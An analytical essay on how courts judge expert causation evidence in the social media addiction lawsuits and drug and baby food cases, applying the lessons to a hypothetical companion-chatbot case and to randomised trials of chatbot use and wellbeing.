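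These effects are not large. The companies cited a 2019 paper by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski against Twenge, who replied that even their data showed a correlation of −0.056 between hours on social media and well-being. That correlation accounts for about 0.3% of the variance, compared with 2.25% for a violent-game study with a correlation of 0.15. The survey found a relative risk of 1.35 for persistent sadness among frequent users. Even if social media caused the whole difference, it would account for only about 26% of their cases, and a court that relied on relative risk alone would require more than 50%. The plaintiffs' advantage over California was that the researchers had measured outcomes including depression and suicidal thoughts.

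### The objections to the experts

Kuhl took her approach from *Garner*, the case of the railway worker with lymphoma. The appeals court in that case had told trial judges not to second-guess a qualified expert who reasons sensibly from limited data. Kuhl rejected nearly all of the companies' objections, ruling that they were matters for cross-examination.

The most basic objection was that the experts had inferred causation from studies that couldn't show it. Many of these studies were cross-sectional, meaning the researchers measured social media use and mood at the same time, and many relied on teenagers' own estimates of their use. Kuhl answered that no expert had relied on such studies alone, and that courts should consider a body of research as a whole. She also quoted the psychiatrist Kara Bagot, who had testified that nobody can run a double-blind trial of social media because people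 know whether they are using it.

That is a good reason to let a jury hear the experts, but it doesn't make the cross-sectional studies more informative. Ramin Mojtabai, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, agreed under questioning that pooling such studies "doesn't fix" the limitations of each one, though he said the pooled result would be more reliable. Pooling only reduces the error due to chance, and can't show whether the unhappiness or the social media use came first. The longitudinal studies and experiments therefore matter far more than the number of surveys, and it was up to the companies' lawyers to convince a jury of that.

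Several experts had also sounded less certain outside court. Telzer told the *New York Times* in 2023, "We can't make causal claims that social media is changing the brain." Kuhl thought Telzer was describing the limits of one study, which is a fair reading. But Telzer co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the associations between adolescents' social media use and their well-being "inconclusive". Kuhl replied that the paper had five authors, that they might not have reviewed the same literature as Telzer did for the lawsuit, and that the companies could ask Telzer about it at trial. This is one of the weaker parts of the ruling, because newer research could explain why Telzer was more cautious in 2023, but not why a paper she co-wrote in 2025 was cautious too.

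The companies also objected that the experts grouped different illnesses and different apps together. A federal judge in New York had criticised experts for combining disorders in litigation over acetaminophen, but Kuhl distinguished that case because its plaintiffs sought compensation for only two conditions, while the plaintiffs before her alleged a wide range of mental harm. Christakis compared the apps to brands of cigarette, which doctors don't study one at a time. Kuhl couldn't judge whether the differences between the apps mattered, because the companies had given her no evidence of which features each app had at what time.

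This objection could be stronger for chatbot makers, because a companion app such as Pally and a general assistant that helps with homework have less in common than Instagram and TikTok do. An expert who cites a study of one chatbot in a case about another should expect to explain why the two are alike, and a defendant who has learned from Kuhl's ruling will bring records showing how they differ.

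Another dispute was about social media addiction, which the standard diagnostic manuals don't recognise. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist, sums up addiction as a matter of control, compulsion, craving and consequences. The companies' lawyers argued that her definition covered almost any pleasure, and when they asked whether people could become addicted to Victorian novels, she said it was possible. But when they asked about a runner who gets irritable after missing a run, she declined to diagnose him, and Kuhl noted that her four words summarise criteria psychiatrists already use for drugs and alcohol.

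The companies' objection about dose was stronger. Drew Cingel, who studies media and child development at the University of California, Davis, testified that as little as two minutes a day could be harmful if it interfered with sleep. Telzer would not define "heavy" use in hours, only by whether it disrupted a teenager's life. Kuhl accepted both positions. Not relying on hours alone makes some sense, because an hour at midnight may do more harm than an hour at noon. But if experts define heavy use partly by the problems it causes, heavy users can be expected to have more problems. The federal judge in the baby food litigation, who demanded proof of harm at realistic levels of exposure, might have required the experts to specify an amount of use.

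Kuhl was also lenient about the Bradford Hill factors. Goldfield had not used them since graduate school, and Twenge had learned of them from a Substack post, but Kuhl found both qualified because they knew the subject. In *Onglyza*, an expert was excluded partly because he did not weigh the factors against one another. Twenge had not done so either, but Kuhl excused this because Twenge had concluded that social media satisfied all nine factors and the companies had not shown an error on any of them. The companies could have challenged her conclusion on specificity, since the plaintiffs blamed social media for depression, anxiety, eating disorders and more, all of which have other causes.

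The companies' lawyers weakened their own case by misdescribing testimony, which Kuhl caught several times. In one motion they quoted Telzer as saying something in a YouTube video that she didn't say there, and Kuhl wrote that such mistakes did not inspire confidence in their credibility. Her ruling therefore partly reflects how badly the companies argued, and a better-prepared defendant might win on some of the same points.

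### What Kuhl kept out

Kuhl limited what the ten experts could say. Goldfield could not testify about what the companies "knew or should have known", and Bagot could not testify about what they intended, because expertise in mental health doesn't equip a witness to judge what executives were thinking. Both could still use the companies' internal documents as evidence about the apps. The companies had argued that scientists don't normally see such documents and that nobody had peer-reviewed them. Kuhl answered that an expert on a drug's side effects would consult the manufacturer's records.

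Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, could tell the jury that likes, notifications and endless scrolling encourage excessive use, because he had spent years measuring how people respond to such features. He could not testify that excessive use causes depression. After leaving the company, he had also tested Instagram's safety tools, and Kuhl accepted his tests as standard industry practice. The tests were evidence of whether the tools worked as Meta claimed, but she would not have allowed them as evidence that anyone became ill.

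The expert Kuhl excluded was Lotte Rubaek, a Danish psychologist who leads a team that treats children and adolescents who harm themselves. Rubaek had also sat on Meta's panel of advisers on suicide and self-injury. She would have testified that social media and its design can contribute to self-harm, eating disorders and suicide. But she had neither systematically reviewed the research nor submitted a report, and the plaintiffs couldn't identify any method she had used to draw conclusions about notifications or beauty filters from her work with patients. Kuhl accepted that a clinician can diagnose a patient and discuss what contributed to that patient's injury, but general causation requires a different kind of knowledge. If a psychiatrist relied only on having treated a dozen heavy users of companion chatbots, her testimony on general causation would probably be excluded for the same reason,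 though her testimony about Tess could be very useful.

### Design and content

The companies' main argument was that no expert could separate the effects of their design from the effects of what users posted. During Bagot's deposition, the sworn questioning before trial, a lawyer asked whether she knew of any study in which everyone saw the same posts and videos but one group had different features. "I can't name any offhand," she replied, and said this was mainly because content is "sort of intertwined with the features". Blavin, a lawyer for the companies, went further at a hearing and said that no studies show the independent impact of features, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users' Authority to Testify on Distress*.

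Kuhl held that the plaintiffs didn't have to rule out content as a cause. Section 230 bars claims that blame a company for publishing a post or failing to take it down, but not claims that the app's design was a substantial factor in a teenager's compulsive use, even if she would have been fine on an app with no posts. If plaintiffs had to rule out content, no platform could ever be liable for its design, because nobody would use an app with no posts.

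She also had a scientific answer. Many of the studies had found harm without regard to what the participants were looking at, and in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's ruling she wrote that this "tends to suggest that the harms are content neutral" and that design features caused them. That doesn't follow, because researchers who don't measure content can't find out whether it matters. Suppose that scrolling is harmless and that one video in twenty promotes extreme dieting and does all the damage. A girl who watches 40 videos a day sees two of the harmful ones, and a girl who watches 200 sees ten. A researcher who records only how much each girl watches will find more illness among the heavier users, and even a neat dose-response pattern, although the content did all the harm.

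Experiments in which people give up social media have the same problem, since anyone who quits Instagram loses the endless scroll and the dieting videos together. To show that design matters, researchers would have to vary the features while holding the posts constant, which is what the lawyer asked Bagot about. A weaker but useful test is whether the harm is the same among teenagers who see very different things. Mojtabai's testimony that most results appeared "regardless of content" would help only if the researchers had compared kinds of content rather than ignoring content altogether.

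Kuhl's conclusion may still be right for some harms. A girl who stays up until two because the next video always starts by itself will be tired in the morning whatever the videos show. Depression is harder because design may do its damage through content. If a girl becomes depressed because autoplay led her to watch 200 videos instead of 40, the design and the content both caused it. Kuhl left juries to award damages only for the part of the harm that the companies' negligence caused, and she compared this to the case of a worker who becomes depressed after a wrongful dismissal and a divorce. But the dismissal and the divorce could each have happened without the other, whereas autoplay does this kind of harm through the videos it plays, so no one can say what share of the depression each caused.

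A chatbot maker such as Pally's may have trouble using Section 230 as a defence, because the statute protects a company from liability for information that someone else provides, and nobody else writes Pally's replies. Courts have not settled the question. The maker can still argue that the First Amendment protects the replies, and Tess would then again need to separate Pally's design (the stored memories and the unprompted messaging) from the content of its messages.

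### The federal court's list of features

In an earlier ruling on school districts' complaints, Gonzalez Rogers had gone through the design feature by feature, deciding which alleged defects could support a claim and which ones Section 230 or the First Amendment ruled out. She repeated both lists on 9 February 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

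| A claim may rest on | A claim may not rest on |
|---|---|
| Weak age checks | Feeds with no beginning or end |
| Weak parental controls and notifications to parents | Algorithms that promote addictive engagement |
| No opt-in limits on the length and frequency of sessions | No default limits on the length and frequency of sessions |
| Obstacles to deleting or deactivating an account | No blocks at certain times, such as school hours or late at night |
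| Filters that change a user's appearance, and no labels on edited images | Notifications of other users' content, timed to promote addiction |
| Poor processes for reporting child sexual abuse material | Recommending minors' accounts to adult strangers, publishing minors' locations, and short or disappearing posts |

The right-hand column includes some of the features that the plaintiffs' experts in Los Angeles blamed most, such as the endless feed. A plaintiff could therefore make the endless feed central to her case before Kuhl but could not base a claim on it in the federal proceeding.

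The February order concerned the school district of Breathitt County, in rural Kentucky, which wanted compensation for the cost of dealing with its students' compulsive use of social media. The district claimed about $62,000 for items such as phone holders and monitoring software, about $2,000 for damage from a TikTok challenge, and between $2.2 million and $3.0 million for the time of teachers and other staff. The companies asked for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. Gonzalez Rogers applied Kentucky's version of the substantial factor test, which lets a jury rely on circumstantial evidence as long as it points to a probable cause rather than just a possible one.

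The district had no study that isolated the effect of, say, a weak age check, so it relied on a chain of inferences. Internal documents showed that the companies knew of many users under 13. In a 2021 survey, 19.2% of the district's sixth graders said that they checked social media "every couple of minutes". A principal said under oath that this disrupted lessons and took up administrators' time. Gonzalez Rogers reasoned that a jury could infer from this evidence that proper age checks would have kept these children off the apps and spared the school the disruption.

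This argument about age checks is the most convincing one in the order because it does not require separating design from content. A child without an account gets neither the features nor the posts. A chatbot plaintiff could make the same argument. If Tess had been eleven and Pally's maker had promised to exclude children under 13, she would need evidence that a working age check would have stopped her and that Pally harmed her, but not evidence about which part of Pally caused the harm.

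The argument about screen time is much weaker. Under the judge's list, the district could complain that the companies lacked good opt-in limits, but not that they failed to set limits by default. But its evidence included a projection that more than 99% of teenagers on Instagram would not use an opt-in tool. If so, the tool's absence can't have made much difference, and the district can't base its claim on the lack of default limits, which might have worked. Parental controls raise the same doubt, since they were switched on for only 0.15% of young people's Facebook accounts and 0.38% of their Instagram accounts. The district blamed the low figures on the way Meta designed the controls, but a jury could also conclude that most parents weren't interested.

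Gonzalez Rogers agreed with Kuhl that the evidence did not have to separate the effects of features that could support liability from the effects of those barred by Section 230. The companies cited patent and antitrust cases that require experts to apportion damages, but she declined to extend that rule to Section 230. If evidence about a barred feature threatened to confuse the jury, she could exclude it at trial under Rule 403, which allows judges to exclude evidence whose dangers substantially outweigh its value. She also rejected the objection that the district had not shown which app caused which harm. An older case had failed because a woman exposed to fragrances on more than 16,000 occasions couldn't identify whose products were involved in most of them. Here there were only five apps, and the companies' own documents confirmed that millions of teenagers used them almost constantly.

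### Rule 702 in the federal cases

Gonzalez Rogers had to apply the amended Rule 702, and the plaintiffs' experts mostly met its standard. On 18 February 2026, Law360's *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction* reported that she had refused to exclude six experts on the disruption and cost to schools. She also admitted much of the testimony on general causation, despite objections very similar to those Kuhl had heard.

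On 30 March the judge excluded three opinions from two of the defence's experts. According to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026), the companies could not present expert testimony that social media isn't harmful for children. They could still challenge the plaintiffs' research in cross-examination. Chatbot makers could face the same problem, because testimony that a product is safe needs studies of its own and is harder to support than testimony that no one has proved harm.

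Defence lawyers think she let in too much expert testimony. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) summarises an article by three of the firm's lawyers, who argue that the court left the jury to decide questions that the amended rule gives to the judge. They repeat the companies' complaints that the experts relied on general research about social media, went beyond what the studies showed, and failed to connect their opinions to specific features. They contrast her decision with recent rulings in cases against the pistol maker Sig Sauer and over the blood pressure drug valsartan, where judges excluded experts after looking closely at how they had applied their methods.

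The firm advises defendants, but its complaint about specific features has some merit. An expert who shows that social media harms teenagers has not shown that weak parental controls do, and the amended rule requires the judge to decide whether the expert has reliably connected the two. The contrast with the other cases is weaker evidence, because stricter rulings about a pistol and a contaminated drug don't show that a more lenient ruling about apps was wrong.

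### The trial of K.G.M.'s case

A 20-year-old woman, called K.G.M. in the court papers and Kaley by the lawyers, brought the first case to reach a jury in Los Angeles. According to *Meta, YouTube must pay $6m in Calif. damages over youth's mental health* (Yuan, 2026), she argued that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay had addicted her to Instagram and YouTube, and that the addiction had worsened her depression, anxiety, body dysmorphia and other problems. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial, but Meta and YouTube did not. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified.

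The companies' main defence was that other things had caused K.G.M.'s problems. They pointed to divorce and verbal abuse in her family, conflicts with relatives, trouble at school and difficulties with other people. This defence failed, partly because she claimed the apps had worsened her condition, and she didn't have to prove they had created it. Under the substantial factor test, a jury could believe everything the companies said about her family and still find for her.

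After nine days of deliberation, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed or operated their apps, that this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., and that they had failed to warn of the danger. It awarded $3 million in compensation. It also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million. K.G.M.'s lawyers said the vote was ten to two. A civil verdict in California needs nine of the twelve jurors.

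The verdict settles much less about the science than the headlines suggested. The jurors had to decide whether negligence contributed to one woman's harm, not how many teenagers the apps harm or which studies to believe. They could have given more weight to her own history or to the companies' emails than to any meta-analysis, and another jury could reach a different verdict. Experts disagree about the scientific premise behind the verdicts. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* oversimplifies when it argues that experts keep calling the premise wrong, since ten experts had qualified to defend it in court.

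Meta and YouTube asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and she refused on 9 June 2026. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design caused K.G.M.'s harms "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". She came to a similar conclusion about YouTube. The test is lenient because the evidence only has to be able to support the verdict, even if the judge would have reached a different one. Insurance Journal reported that Kuhl also relied on her repeated instructions to the jurors not to consider content. Nobody can check whether they followed those instructions, and hearing how autoplay works may well have led jurors to think about the videos it played.

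Both companies said they would appeal. Their strongest arguments are probably legal, about Section 230 and the First Amendment, because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's view of the facts. If an appeals court decides that infinite scroll is part of publishing, as Gonzalez Rogers in effect did, K.G.M. could lose her verdict without any court finding fault with the science.

### The cases that followed

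The companies kept arguing that the plaintiffs' problems had other causes. Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Kuhl allowed sensitive evidence of such causes in the later cases. Daily Journal's *Judge narrows expert testimony ahead of second social media bellwether trial* reported that before the second trial she also let in newly produced data from the plaintiff's accounts but barred part of a late analysis by Snap's expert. The second plaintiff, a young man who said he had become addicted as a child, reached a settlement in principle with TikTok at the start of July. He later dismissed his claims against Meta, which paid him nothing. Just as K.G.M.'s verdict does not show that Instagram harms everyone, this dismissal does not show that it was harmless to him, because plaintiffs drop cases for many reasons,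 including the cost of a trial and reluctance to discuss their family's troubles in public.

State governments have sued mostly under consumer protection laws, where the legal questions are different. The day before K.G.M.'s verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law, in a case about online safety and addictive design. Tennessee has sued Meta in its own courts under a similar statute. As with Pally's advertisement, a win for the state may be stronger evidence about a company's honesty than about its product's effects on teenagers.

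A coalition of 29 states had a larger case against Meta before Gonzalez Rogers. At a hearing in April 2026, Meta conceded that neither side had told her which statements the states considered deceptive (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion*, 2026, footnote). She ordered the states to identify them before trial. In June she mostly denied both sides' requests to win without a trial, and she planned to seat an advisory jury of eight in August to help her decide. Law360 reported that the states proposed penalties of $1.4 trillion, which she called unreasonable, and that Meta proposed $4 million, which she said was "not even a slap on the hand".

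Meta settled with the states in August 2026. The settlement is poor evidence of what either side believed about the research. With that much money at stake, Meta would have had good reason to pay something, and the states to accept less than they had asked for, even if each side was confident in its own scientists.

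## Why courts exclude some causation experts

Judge Kuhl let nearly all of the plaintiffs' experts testify against the social media companies, but many product cases end before any expert testifies to a jury. If a judge excludes the plaintiffs' experts on general causation, the plaintiffs have no one to testify that the product can cause the illness, and the company normally wins without a trial. Judges have recently excluded such experts in cases about a painkiller, baby food and a diabetes drug. An appeals court has since reversed much of the painkiller ruling, so the three cases also show how far judges disagree about what makes an expert unreliable.

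### Acetaminophen: combining two diagnoses

In 2022, families began suing the maker of Tylenol and retailers that sell store-brand versions of the drug, acetaminophen (also called paracetamol). They alleged that mothers' use of the drug during pregnancy had caused their children's autism or ADHD. In *In re Acetaminophen* (2023), Judge Denise Cote of the Southern District of New York called the experts on both sides "eminently qualified" but excluded all five of the plaintiffs' experts. Her ruling ended about 550 cases.

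The plaintiffs' main expert, Andrea Baccarelli, dean of Harvard's school of public health, had done a single Bradford Hill analysis covering autism, ADHD and symptoms of either. Cote objected that the two disorders have different diagnostic criteria, and that combining them hid how little evidence there was on autism. She also thought studies of symptoms were irrelevant, because the plaintiffs wanted compensation for diagnosed disorders. A second group of plaintiffs then hired Roberta Ness, an epidemiologist who limited her opinion to ADHD. Cote (2024) excluded her as well in *In re Acetaminophen*, mainly for how she had handled genetics and chosen among studies.

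Genetics matters here because it could be a confounder, another cause that produces the association. ADHD is highly heritable. If the genes involved also make a woman more likely to take painkillers, her child could inherit ADHD from her and the drug would wrongly appear to be the cause. One research team checked for this by studying fathers, whose pills can't reach the womb. Fathers' use before conception was also associated with ADHD, which suggests that something about the families explains the link. Baccarelli replied that couples share medicine cabinets, so a father's use might partly reflect the mother's. Cote dismissed this as speculation.

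The Second Circuit disagreed with Cote on 13 July 2026. In *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co.; Phippen v. Walgreen Co* (2026), Judge Guido Calabresi vacated both judgments and reinstated Baccarelli and two other experts. He noted that scientists outside the lawsuit had also analysed autism and ADHD together, and that Johnson & Johnson's own staff had grouped them in an internal review. The study of fathers had found that fathers' acetaminophen use was correlated with mothers' use, so Baccarelli's reply was a normal scientific argument for a jury to weigh. He added that preferring one study to another is not cherry-picking if the expert gives a coherent scientific reason. The court left the decision about Ness to Cote and took no position on whether acetaminophen causes either disorder.

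This makes it harder for chatbot makers to object when an expert analyses depression and anxiety together. The expert can now cite a federal appeals court, provided that researchers in the field also combine the two. But Calabresi added that some conditions may be too distinct to combine, and an expert who combined depression, delusions and eating disorders would need a much fuller justification.

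Two of the five experts remained excluded. Robert Cabrera found every Bradford Hill factor except specificity satisfied but never explained how much weight each one carried, so a juror who rejected one of his findings could not have told whether his conclusion still held. Stan Louie testified that taking acetaminophen for at least 28 days in a pregnancy doubles the risk of both autism and ADHD. He cited three studies as evidence about diagnoses of the two disorders, but two covered only ADHD and the third didn't measure diagnoses.

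Louie had also misread an average. The studies compared women who took no acetaminophen with women who took it for anything from about 28 days to the whole pregnancy. An average doubling of risk in the second group doesn't mean that the risk doubles at day 28. An expert on chatbots could easily make the same mistake. Suppose that 2% of teenagers who never use a companion chatbot become severely depressed each year. Among those who use one for more than an hour a day, four fifths use it for less than two hours and have a risk of 2.5%, and the rest use it for more than five hours and have a risk of 10%. The average risk for the whole group is 4%, a relative risk of 2, although most of its members have a relative risk of 1.25. Tess used Pally for about three hours a night, which falls between these two levels of use, so a jury could learn almost nothing about her risk from the average.

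### Baby food: evidence that does not fit the product

In February 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California excluded all five experts in the baby food litigation who blamed the products for autism or ADHD. Expert testimony has to "fit" the question the jury must answer, which was whether the defendants' food could cause these disorders, not whether lead could. The plaintiffs had hundreds of studies of lead and arsenic, but none that examined baby food, or any other food, as a cause of either disorder.

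The experts needed to know how much of each metal a child would get from a given brand's food. The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote sample menus, and a dietician, Priscilla Barr, judged whether they were plausible, by which she meant that at least one child in the United States might eat that way. One menu used 24 of the 103 Beech-Nut products in the lawsuit, and Barr didn't know why the lawyers had picked those. In another, a child ate "Blueberry & Purple Carrot Yogis" every day for two and a half years. Corley thought the lawyers were at least as likely to have chosen foods for their metal content as to have chosen them to reflect any child's real diet.

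An exposure scientist, Rachael Jones, then used the menus to estimate daily intake. Her method was sound, but the menus made her results useless. She also had to correct her figures twice, and her estimate of how much lead babies aged six months to a year got on average from one company's products fell from 26.4 to 6.52 micrograms a day. The causation experts read the new figures and said their opinions hadn't changed, but didn't explain why. This is probably the most damaging detail in the ruling, because it is hard to believe that their conclusion depended much on the dose if a drop of three quarters didn't change it.

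The plaintiffs pointed out that the judge in the litigation over the weedkiller Roundup had not required a precise dose. Corley replied that Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, does not occur in nature, so studies of people exposed to it were in effect studies of the product. But lead and arsenic are widespread, and a child with lead in her blood may have got it from paint or water.

The studies were also a poor match for the claims. For lead and autism, the experts relied on four studies that measured exposure before the outcome. Two tested women during pregnancy and found no statistically significant link between lead and autism. The other two found links between lead and autistic traits on a questionnaire, rather than diagnosed autism. None of the four measured lead at the ages when children eat baby food. One study linked lead in early childhood to diagnosed ADHD, but only in boys,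 and only at blood levels higher than any of the averages Jones had estimated.

Corley did admit testimony from Kevin Shapiro, a neurologist who explained how the metals might affect a developing brain. Shapiro had far less to prove because he offered no opinion on whether the products could cause autism or ADHD.

Corley's treatment of symptoms is hard to reconcile with the Second Circuit's. When the plaintiffs argued that gradations of autistic behaviour are informative, she answered that "this is a court of law, not a doctor's office or a research lab." Five months later, the Second Circuit accepted an analysis by Baccarelli that used studies of symptoms. The rulings are partly compatible, since Baccarelli also had studies of diagnosed children, and Corley objected mainly to using traits to prove that exposure came before the disorder. But the Second Circuit's rulings don't bind federal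 judges in California, where many chatbot companies have their headquarters. An expert there who has only scores on a depression questionnaire has more reason to worry about Corley's ruling than to be reassured by the Second Circuit's.

### Onglyza: one result that might be chance

Parag Goyal, the expert in the litigation over the diabetes drug Onglyza, relied on the kind of evidence chatbot plaintiffs would want, a trial that randomly assigned 16,492 patients to the drug or a placebo. In that trial, 3.5% of patients on the drug were hospitalized with heart failure, compared with 2.8% of those on the placebo (*Onglyza Product Cases*, California Court of Appeal, 2023).

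But the investigators had designed the trial mainly to count heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, and the drug had no effect on those. Heart failure was one of ten secondary outcomes, and the only one with a statistically significant difference. If a drug does nothing and researchers test ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The outcomes in this trial overlapped, so the chance was probably lower, but it was high enough for the investigators to warn that the heart failure result might be a false positive. Later observational studies found no link between the drug and heart failure, and neither did the company's scientists when they pooled 20 other trials.

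The plaintiffs had a reasonable reply. In a later paper, the investigators reported that the difference remained significant after they adjusted for multiple comparisons, though they still wanted other trials to confirm it. The appeals court was careful not to hold that one randomised trial can never be enough. Goyal himself did the most to undermine his opinion. He agreed that the finding needed replication, but then argued that the trial met the consistency factor on its own because it had included many kinds of patient. He also compared the drug to a different class of diabetes drugs that were known to cause heart failure, rather than to drugs in its own class, for which studies had found no such effect. The trial judge concluded that he had chosen his methods to suit his results. Insurance Journal's *Case Dismissed* (2024) reported that the Sixth Circuit upheld his exclusion from the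 parallel federal cases in February 2024.

The plaintiffs had nobody to replace him. Their statistician said he wasn't qualified to give an opinion on medical causation, and the judge refused them time to find another expert. They also pointed to the drug's label, which now warned of heart failure. The appeals court did not treat the warning as an admission of causation, because it only repeated the result of the one trial. A chatbot company that warns vulnerable users after a single worrying study could expect courts to treat its warning the same way.

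### Garner: a gap the experts explained

An expert does not, however, need a study that states her exact conclusion. In the California Court of Appeal's *Garner v. BNSF Railway Company* (2024), the plaintiff's father, Melvin, had breathed diesel exhaust for about four decades and died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. Andrew Salmon, one of the plaintiff's experts, calculated that exposure like Melvin's would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers of all kinds per million people. The trial judge excluded the experts because they had no study of diesel exhaust and lymphoma.

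The appeals court reversed because the experts had explained why evidence about cancer in general applied to this cancer. Salmon's method came from California's environmental health agency. A second expert, Joseph Landolph, explained that diesel exhaust damages DNA directly, so its effects aren't confined to one organ. The baby food experts similarly had to justify applying evidence about exposure in the womb to exposure in infancy, but they said little more than that the brain keeps developing.

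*Garner* is of limited help to chatbot plaintiffs, however. The railway had argued its motions poorly, attaching no studies or statements from its own experts. According to Mondaq's *What is the trial court's role as gatekeeper of expert testimony*, it also offered no evidence that the experts' reasoning was unsound. The appeals court reviewed the exclusion afresh because the exclusion had ended the case, whereas the *Onglyza* court asked only whether the trial judge had abused their discretion. The son also sued under a federal law that makes a railway liable to its workers if its negligence played any part in the injury, however small. That helped him, because roughly 40% of Americans get cancer at some point, so even 3,875 extra cancers per million is a relative risk of only about 1.01. Tess could not win on a relative risk that low alone.

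### The same faults in a case about Pally

Suppose Tess used Pally 3, a version of the app that its maker has since replaced with Pally 4. Her expert on general causation could make at least six kinds of mistakes.

| Fault | What Tess's expert might do |
|---|---|
| Wrong exposure | Cite studies of chatbots in general, or of Pally 2, without explaining why they apply to Pally 3 at three hours a night |
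| Wrong outcome | Treat a rise in loneliness scores as proof that Pally 3 can cause severe depression |
| Wrong population | Apply a result from adult volunteers to sixteen-year-olds |
| Selective reading | Reject a study that found no harm because users estimated their own hours, then rely on another with the same weakness |
| One unreplicated finding | Build the whole opinion on the only bad result in an experiment that measured ten outcomes |
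| Confounding left unaddressed | Compare heavy users with non-users without asking how many were already anxious |

Wrong exposure will be the hardest problem to avoid because the software changes so often. A defendant could argue that every update creates a new product that needs its own studies. Accepting that argument in full would protect any company that updates its software faster than scientists can publish. A California court following *Garner* should reject it if the expert explains why a result from one version applies to another. She might show, for example, that Pally 2 and Pally 3 sent the same kinds of message to absent users and behaved alike when she gave them the same test. The argument is much stronger if the defendant can prove that Pally 3 no longer did what made Pally 2 harmful.

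Corley's contrast between glyphosate and lead applies here. A study of Pally's own users resembles a study of glyphosate, because the exposure comes from the defendant. But if the expert's theory is that chatbots harm teenagers by agreeing with everything they say, the exposure is more like lead, because Tess may also have been flattered by her friends and by the general assistant she uses for homework. The expert would then need to show how much Pally 3 flattered its users and that this amount can cause depression. If Tess's lawyers made up a transcript of a typical evening, it would be no better as evidence than the menus.

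Confounding is easier to deal with, because an expert doesn't have to rule out every other explanation, though she can't ignore an obvious one. In *Engilis v. Monsanto Company* (2025), a man was diagnosed with a blood cancer after spraying Roundup several times a month for about 24 years. The Ninth Circuit upheld the exclusion of his expert, who had not reliably ruled out obesity as a cause. That case was about one man's illness, but the same problem arises with general causation. Anxious teenagers, for example, may be more likely both to seek out a companion chatbot and to become depressed. Tess's expert should therefore prefer studies that measured anxiety before participants started using the app, and say how much of the association remained after the researchers adjusted for it.

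## Randomised experiments on chatbots and users' wellbeing

Anxious teenagers may be more likely to use chatbots in the first place, and random assignment deals with this problem better than any statistical adjustment can. Since early 2025, researchers have published several randomised trials of chatbots, each with close to a thousand participants or more. These trials are good evidence that a chatbot's manner can change adults' attachment to it and how they judge their quarrels with other people. They provide very little evidence that companion chatbots make anyone ill.

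### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI staff helped to run one of the first large trials, so the company would find it awkward to call the work unreliable. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, contact with friends and family, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

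The result a plaintiff would most like to quote is that people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. For each standard deviation of extra daily use, loneliness was 0.03 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4, and dependence was 0.10 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. But participants chose how long to spend, and someone whose boyfriend leaves in the second week may well both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, which doesn't account for a later break-up. As evidence that longer use causes these outcomes, the trial is therefore no better than a good longitudinal survey, and an expert who told a jury otherwise could fairly be challenged in cross-examination.

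The randomised comparisons produced smaller and less alarming results. Participants assigned to use voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower on loneliness than those assigned to use text, and 0.07 to 0.11 points lower on dependence. Participants assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who could choose their topics, but less dependent.

Even these comparisons are not purely random, because the researchers adjusted for daily use, which the assignment had itself changed. People assigned the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people assigned text averaged 4.4. Suppose a mildly lonely person will happily chat aloud for six minutes, but only a very lonely one will type for that long. Comparing voice and text users with equal minutes would then compare mildly lonely people with very lonely ones, making the voice look better than it is.

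The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the drop. A bigger worry is that the results cover only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Some dropped out, and the researchers excluded others for reasons such as missing three days in a row. If ChatGPT made someone miserable and she quit in the second week, the results would not include her.

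### Setting the dose by chance

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. The trait was relationship-seeking, which included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. They made five versions of one model, from cold and formal (−1) to very warm (+1), and randomly assigned British adults to one of them. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation,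 91% reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the versions.

Varying the trait by degrees can show a dose-response relationship, which a comparison of two versions can't. Hill counted such a relationship in favour of causation, but in a survey people choose their own dose, and if unhappy people choose more, a gradient appears even when the product has no effect. When the dose is assigned at random, unhappy people are no more likely than others to get a high one. A consistent curve across five versions is also harder to attribute to a flaw in one version, and an expert can place a real product on it.

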